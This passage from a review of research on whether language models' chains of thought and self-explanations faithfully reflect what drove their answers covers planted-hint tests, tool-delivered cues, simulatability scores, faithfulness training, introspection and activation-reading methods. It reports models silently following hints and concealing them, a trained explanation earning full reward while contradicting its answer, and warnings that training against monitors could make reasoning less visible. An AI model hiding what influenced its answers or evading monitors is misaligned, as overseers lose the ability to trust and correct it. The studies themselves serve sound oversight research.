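Models were more likely to disclose the two hints that look most like cheating. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. We'd expect the opposite if models mainly left out influences that would look bad.

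People who see only the final reply learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one option and didn't ask them to list influences.

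The most recent results for proprietary models come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on graduate-level science questions that each model could already answer. The hint was a metadata tag that gave a wrong answer. To correct for chance, the researchers took the share of questions on which a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted the share on which it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was only average in how often it failed to mention it, so how easily a hint sways a model is a poor guide to how openly the model reports it.

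### Cues that arrive through a tool

Few cues outside a test look like an answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's leanings, such as being liberal or conservative. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email lookup by an AI agent. They counted a chain of thought as disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely named the preference.

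All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for Olmo 3.1 32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary gave the preference explicitly. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven models and widened it in four. Agents get much of their information from tools, so tests that put the cue in the user's message probably overestimate disclosure in actual use.

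Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify the tailored answers. If it were shown one answer that followed a cue and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more tailored 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the conversation and answer added at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

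### What silence and mentions leave open

An explanation is far shorter than the computation behind an answer, so it has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly classes incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In one experiment, they sampled many chains of thought for the same question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, the figure was close to 90 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint. It stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models, and extra samples hardly raised the figure for hints in metadata or visual marks.

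The 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that rarely mentions the hint can still be likely to do so at least once in 16 attempts. If each chain of thought has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. Someone who read only one of those explanations would see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. The experiment shows that the model can produce the missing information, which helps a researcher who can sample repeatedly but not a person with one reply.

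Another of their experiments gives better support to the argument. They took a chain of thought that the model had written with the hint present, but that didn't mention it, and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question. They then measured

indirect effect = p(hinted option | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted option | plain question, original reasoning).

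If the probability of the hinted option rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. With the professor hint, the effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint therefore still carried some of its influence to the answer. A reader would see an argument for C without learning that the professor hint had prompted it.

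A cue can also make the written reasoning have less effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 examples with and without a cue and counted the reasoning steps that affected the answer. Adding the cue sharply reduced that number, including in the 37 examples where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. The hint test leaves out such cases because the cue doesn't change the answer.

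Mentioning a hint is weak evidence by itself that a model's explanation matches what changed its answer. The model may bring up the hint in a last check after reaching its answer by other means, or mention it without giving it as a reason. Dhoot and colleagues found that, in the final version of Olmo 3 32B, 76 per cent of the chains of thought that a judge had classed as concealing the hint still mentioned the planted metadata somewhere. Many discussed a success rate listed beside the planted answer. An explanation that does credit the hint may also omit everything else that affected the answer.

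*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava dispute much of the evidence for this, but they claim only that leaving out something that affected the answer doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Both positions can be right, because an explanation may reflect some of what produced the answer and still be a poor basis for trusting that answer.

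### When the model needs to write things down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and asking whether it contains enough for developers to monitor a model. The text should then be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

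Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Google's Gemini models by planting hints that take some calculation to decode. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on their eleven models. One hint was the expression (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

For most models, silent use of such hints fell almost to chance level. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but nearly always wrote out the decoding. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, at 17 points above chance, though it was given a somewhat different kind of hint.

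This supports METR's view, with two reservations. The standard for disclosure differed between the two kinds of hint: for a simple hint, the reasoning had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it, while for a complex hint it only had to work through the calculation, even if the model never gave the result as its reason for choosing C. The models may also have followed complex hints less often because they are less willing to act on a planted answer once they have to reason about it.

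Whether a calculation has to be written down also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by comparing how accurately a model decoded hints with a chain of thought and when it had to answer immediately. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, accuracy was 44 to 56 percentage points higher with a chain of thought for GPT-5.5, but at most 12 points higher for Opus 4.8, which could decode most of them without writing anything. Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to, and silent following stayed at or below 30 per cent for every combination of model and hint. This is encouraging for now, but models could more easily stop writing out steps they don't need, and the researchers warn that training a model against a monitor could have this effect.

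The argument also applies only to influences that require calculation. A model can prefer one applicant over another because of their sex without calculating anything, so it would not have to write that preference down.

### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, without a planted cue. The test is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria a model uses, and so help an observer predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive factor. An observer who reads this should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

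The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts what the model will answer to the related one. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose the observer makes predictions for 100 related questions and gets 70 right without the explanations and 80 with them. Mistakes fall from 30 to 20, so the NSG is 10/30, or 33 per cent. An observer who goes from 90 right to 93 gets nearly the same score, 30 per cent, because mistakes fall from 10 to 7. The NSG measures only the net change, so the explanations in the first case might have corrected 14 predictions and spoiled 4.

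Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differed in at most a couple of details, and on most subjects both described real cases from the data. Five language models served as observers. Explanations helped the observers for all 18 models tested, 12 of which are shown in the table.

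| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
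| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rises with each increase in model size. In Gemma 3, it doubles between the two smallest models and then levels off. The proprietary models show no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability.

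Some of the gain has little to do with the model's inner workings. Without an explanation, the observers too often predicted that a small change to the question would change the answer. Qwen3-32B, for example, predicted a different answer in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 20.4 per cent, perhaps partly by making the original answer seem less likely to change. The two strongest observers, which made this mistake less often, gained about 5 points in accuracy from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

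Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced average gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. The difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points is relevant to whether models have some access to their own states, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

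Averages also hide misleading explanations. Depending on the model, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times, although the principle implied that the car should carry on again. On moral dilemmas as a whole, the average gain was only 6 per cent, and explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions considerably worse.

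No explanation could bring the score to 100 per cent, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The estimated maximum for Qwen 3 32B was 77.8 per cent, more than twice its actual score.

### Training models to mention what mattered

If a test can score explanations, developers can also use it to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted a random word such as "secretly" or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is B" into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer to the altered question. It got a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

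The second half of the rule matters because a model could get a perfect score on an ordinary hint test by mentioning everything. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of insertions that did and didn't change the answer, and scored the models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If 50 insertions out of 100 change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score 0.

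| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, before and after training | New datasets, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

All the scores in the table are for questions that the researchers kept out of training. Training clearly improved results on the kinds of question the models had trained on. The improvement carried over to new datasets for opinions, especially in Qwen3, but hardly at all for random words.

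Training on one kind of insertion helped only weakly with the other. Llama, trained on opinions, scored 0.18 on random words, up from 0.05 before training. Training on random words did almost nothing for opinions. (The paper's discussion reverses these two results, but its results table matches the description here.) Qwen3 showed no clear transfer in either direction on the familiar datasets. The models seem to have learned mostly to report particular kinds of influence, with little sign yet of a general habit of reporting whatever changed their answers.

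Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models got better at this on familiar material, but still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations. Identifying an influence when asked and mentioning it in an explanation evidently need separate training.

The reward checks only for the inserted word, so a bad explanation can earn it. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options switched the model's answer to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would carry on without worrying whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, though it contradicts the answer and doesn't say that the word influenced the choice.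 The researchers also used the original model's decisions to judge whether a word had influence, and didn't measure how much training had changed those decisions, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the answers rather than in the explanations.

### How one model can pass one test and fail the other

Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of the 18 models in the prediction test. In Zaman and Srivastava's hint test, it failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, for every hint and dataset. Their automated judge made many mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but those mistakes probably don't explain such a large contrast between the two tests.

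The prediction test and the hint test cover different influences. Suppose a model relies on age to diagnose heart disease and always says so, but also follows any answer it finds in a metadata tag and never mentions the tag. Its explanations predict its answers well in the prediction test, because none of the pairs there contains such a tag, but its disclosure rate in the hint test is zero. Another model might always mention the tag but otherwise say only that it weighed all the symptoms. Its disclosure rate would be perfect, but its explanations would be useless for predicting its next diagnosis.

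The tests can disagree about whether training helps. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations from the Olmo 3 models become more useful for prediction over the later stages of training. Dhoot and colleagues found that, of the hints a model in the same family followed, the share it concealed rose from 43 to 57 per cent between two of those stages, then stayed roughly level. Sun concludes more generally that no single measure of explanations is enough for every task.

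Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests will become less informative as models stop following hints. That hadn't happened by October 2026, when all eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested still followed simple hints. But a model that ignored all hints would have no disclosure rate, even though its explanations could still predict its answers well or badly.

The results also depend on which text the researchers read. In Young's experiment, acknowledgements of the hints appeared far more often in the chain of thought than in the final reply. Mayne and colleagues compared the two kinds of text in the Qwen 3 models and found that the explanations written for users were better for predicting what the models would do. Those explanations were about a fifth as long and answered a direct request for the reasons, while the chains of thought may have buried the deciding factor among many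 others. The chain of thought, when available, is therefore the better place to look for an influence that the model wasn't asked about, but an explanation given on request may be better for predicting how the model will treat the next case.

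## What people and models can report about their own decisions

In Mayne and colleagues' test, explanations written by another model were nearly as useful for prediction as a model's own. Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about people in the 1970s, using experiments much like the planted-hint test.

### Reasons that people give

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described experiments in which they knew what had influenced people and could compare it with the reasons people gave. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

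People also named causes that had made no difference. Some participants watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than people who had watched it in quiet, but more than half said the noise had lowered their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general theories about what influences people. Their best evidence was that people who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as its participants reported.

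Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers. Each shopper saw a single arrangement, so none could have discovered the effect, however good their introspection. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Position would then affect the choice through these comparisons, and a shopper who said that the fabric seemed better would be right about the immediate cause.

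*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested how people explain choices they never made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the researcher used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at once, or at most 26 per cent if suspicions reported later are included. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as specific and confident as those for real choices.

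This effect, known as choice blindness, may reflect poor memory for faces as much as poor knowledge of one's own reasons. The choice was also trivial, and some people may have been too polite to contradict the researcher. In a 2013 replication by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interviewer helped them describe how they had made their choice. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the face, but the result shows that how and when someone asks can make a large difference.

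### The argument that a model has no access to its reasons

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models are in a worse position than this, because their explanations come from the same next-token prediction as their answers. A real explanation would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the answer. Sarkar argues that if the model cannot access these, its explanation cannot reflect them, even when one prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" and recommends a warning label, though they may still help users think critically about an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) repeated the argument as their first reason for doubting self-explanations.

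The condition in this argument is partly false for transformers. While a model writes an explanation, its attention heads can read from the positions where it computed the answer. A head in layer 20 can extract whatever its matrices pick up from what the first 19 layers left in the residual stream there. No head can read the weights or the training data, or what the last layer wrote at those positions, which affects later text only through the token chosen. If someone asks for the explanation in a new conversation, the heads cannot read any of the earlier activations.

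A model can have access to information about how it reached an answer without using it in its explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had carried the 1, its estimate of the sum and its lookup of the last digit were still in the residual stream at an earlier position, but the explanation mentioned neither.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) shows that some models do use earlier activations to answer questions about themselves. The model was asked what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey wrote its reply, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. In other runs, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the stream at the earlier sentence. The text was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant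 to say the word. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, did not have this effect.

The model's answer must therefore have depended on something it had computed before the reply, not just on the text. The model also made up a reason for having thought of bread, much as Johansson's participants made up reasons for choosing a face. So part of an answer can depend on an internal state while another part is made up.

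### What would count as privileged access

Privileged access means having information about a model's internal states that an outsider could not get from its text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) treat it as necessary for introspection and show how easily a test can miss it.

One such test, by Ji-An and colleagues, sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It often succeeded, which looked like knowledge of its activations. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the sentences' word embeddings, which contain nothing computed by the model's layers, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. Singh and colleagues also made a version in which the labels still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the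 sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

Another test measured whether a model relies on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome". Llama 3 70B predicted which of three categories the strength of its own belief fell into with 46 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" reached 50 per cent.

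Another check is to compare the model with a different model, because an outsider may infer a great deal from general knowledge. Singh and colleagues also cite a stricter proposal by Song and colleagues that requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues would require a model to represent something about its own states, as well as have privileged access to them. Every output of a model depends on its activations, including a judgement that a film review is negative, and nobody calls that introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large would often be right, and nobody could match it by reading the text, but it would only be comparing a number with a threshold. Such a program could satisfy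 someone who only cares whether a report is reliable. To find out whether the report involves self-monitoring, researchers have to look at how the model produces it.

### Reporting preferences learned in training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each decision depended on five attributes, and the researchers randomly assigned each attribute an importance between −100 and 100. The character always picked the option with the higher score,

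score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where w is the importance of an attribute and x is its value for that option. Suppose that ceiling height counts 80, quiet counts −40 and the other attributes are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, which beats a flat with values of 0.4 and 0.1, at 32 − 4 = 28.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the importance values. They then used the models' new choices to estimate how much importance the models actually gave each attribute, and asked the models in separate conversations to state it. Stated and actual importance correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Answers from the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, correlated with the same values at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the trained models'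 higher correlations.

The researchers then trained the models on correct statements for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the stated values accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the actual ones, up from less than 30. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as the tastes in cereal that the models attributed to Jean Valjean. For those, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the mini model. This second result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model might predict many of the same preferences.

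Plunkett and colleagues do not conclude that the models introspected, because training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences behind them. Each report came in a separate conversation, so the model had no activations from a past choice to read, and its knowledge must have come from its weights. The reports are therefore useful as general rules about what a model will choose, but they provide little evidence about whether it can explain a particular choice.

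### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared how well a model can explain itself with how well another model can explain it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about the original Qwen3-8B, and scored the answers against experimental results.

In one task, the researchers replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and to what. In another task, it had to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a planted hint were removed. The table gives the share of predictions that were right in every detail.

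| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained Qwen clearly has an advantage in explaining Qwen. For the hints, this advantage may come from working out what it would answer with and without the hint. This method uses knowledge an outsider lacks, but it only predicts the model's answers and doesn't describe how the model produces them. The untrained model scored low, which shows that simply asking it for explanations was not enough.

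The advantage extends to closely related models. In a third task, the explaining models received features from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and described what kind of text activates them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 and its instruction-trained version 77.1, while Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues therefore attribute much of the benefit to similar activations. Since a close relative can interpret these activations about as well as the model itself, the model's privileged access is weaker than the kind people usually claim to have to their own minds.

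The methods that supplied the training answers also limit how accurate the explanations can be. For example, the reference descriptions of features contain errors that a model can learn to reproduce.

### Detecting an injected concept

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from another experiment in Lindsey's 2025 paper. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said yes before mentioning the word and then named the concept. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

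Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Injecting the pattern did not push the model towards "yes" on unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the successes. Lindsey also told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the word without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials.

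Failures were more common than successes, and some were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, only the model's detection and naming of the injected concept could be checked. A remark that the thought felt "overly intense" could have been made up.

Several groups found the effect in open-weight models in 2026. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected some injections without false alarms under several prompts. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared during the training stage that compares preferred replies with rejected ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected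 concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model nearly always denied the injections unless it had first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

| Model and condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the activation direction for refusing requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
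| Qwen 32B, normal prompt | 0.3% | Baseline |
| Qwen 32B, after reading the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points above baseline |

A model's denial is poor evidence that it has no relevant information. Training a model to refuse requests seems to suppress its reports of such information, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in Qwen's middle layers that faded towards the output.

Detecting an injected concept and naming it are largely separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that Qwen and Llama models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, but often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information the named concept gave about which of nine concepts had been injected. With the document in the prompt, it gave 1.05 bits. Perfect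 naming of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits.

Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected patterns to two groups of features. One group promotes the answer "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of injected pattern and suppresses the first, which lets the model answer "yes". Other features, mostly in later layers, help it name the concept. This mechanism is more complicated than a single "yes" direction, but a detector of anything unusual could also work this way.

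Singh and colleagues tested that possibility by adding trials in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added a third option, for manipulation through text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test.

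The models may have noticed that something was unusual without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that this does not rule out self-monitoring, since a person can also notice a mood without knowing its cause. They could not test the Claude models because injection requires access to the activations. Still, the results are a good reason not to describe the ability specifically as detecting interference with activations.

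### A reset tool that resets nothing

A report about an internal state is much harder to assess when nobody has deliberately produced that state. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models also had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

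The models could call a tool described as resetting their internal state and clearing accumulated strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task, so progress does not explain the drop in ratings.

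The tool's description alone produced the full effect when the message that followed was neutral. Instructing the models to ignore such language and rate only the progress of the task did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Opus never used the tool when given this instruction.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, with no corresponding change inside. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and the ratings may have reported that change accurately. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. But the models were asked to rate their own state, not the task, so the experiment cannot show that the ratings were false. To test the ratings, a researcher would need an independent measure of that state in the activations.

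The size of the effect is also uncertain because the models chose when to use each tool. The reset tool's description suggested using it when strain was high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. The neutral tool only partly controls for this because its description included no such suggestion.

### Translating activations into text

Instead of relying on a model's own explanation, researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. Unlike the trained weight readers described earlier, this second model takes activations as input, so it can describe what the first model is representing at one point in a text.

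Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompts. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep a secret. One group gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best existing method of reading the models' internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

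These tests are fair because the researchers knew the secrets and the oracles had never trained on activations from the secretive models. But someone investigating an unknown secret could not tell from the oracle's answer alone whether it was one of the 21 per cent that were right.

The other approach does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a paragraph, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph. Their score is

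share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

The score is 0 when the paragraph contains no useful information and 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score means the paragraph carries information about the activation, but some of its claims may still be false. For a text about a dynasty, the paragraph might name a king the text never mentions. The score also doesn't show how much the paragraph reveals beyond the text the model was reading. Before the main training, the copies learned from summaries of the text alone, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

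Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use additional checks. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The translations suggested it had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

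The translators could be accurate even if the original model cannot introspect, because the trained copy, not the original, has learned to put the activations into words. This may not matter to someone who wants to understand a prediction, but a translator's paragraph needs checking just as a self-explanation does, because both are fluent text from a language model.

### How far the comparison with people goes

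The human experiments justify caution about any explanation whose only support is that it sounds sincere and specific. They also show that a good test needs a cause the researcher controls and an outsider's guess for comparison. They do not show that people never know their reasons, and Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which people's stated and actual preferences correlated at about 0.80, the highest correlation researchers have found.

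That is close to the 0.75 of the trained models, but it doesn't mean models are as self-aware as people. The models had practised on correct answers for other characters, and the researchers averaged ten reports for each. A similar score also doesn't show whether people and models arrive at their reports in the same way.

People's mistakes in explaining their own choices don't make a model's mistakes more acceptable. A person who explains a choice with a general theory about people is at least using a theory about their own kind of mind. A language model learns to explain itself from text that people wrote, so its theories are mostly about human minds, as in the account of adding by carrying the 1.

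Researchers can, however, answer questions about a model that they could not answer about the shoppers. They can give the model the same options in every order, with no memory of earlier trials, and measure how position affects that one model's choices. They can then change its activations at each step to find out whether position affected the choice directly or through a comparison of the options.

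## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating. CK had no access to the system, so could not rerun it with different inputs as a researcher could, and had to rely on the law.

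The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to know about automated decisions. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the system was a language model, but the right to an explanation does not depend on the technology.

### An account that did not fit the result

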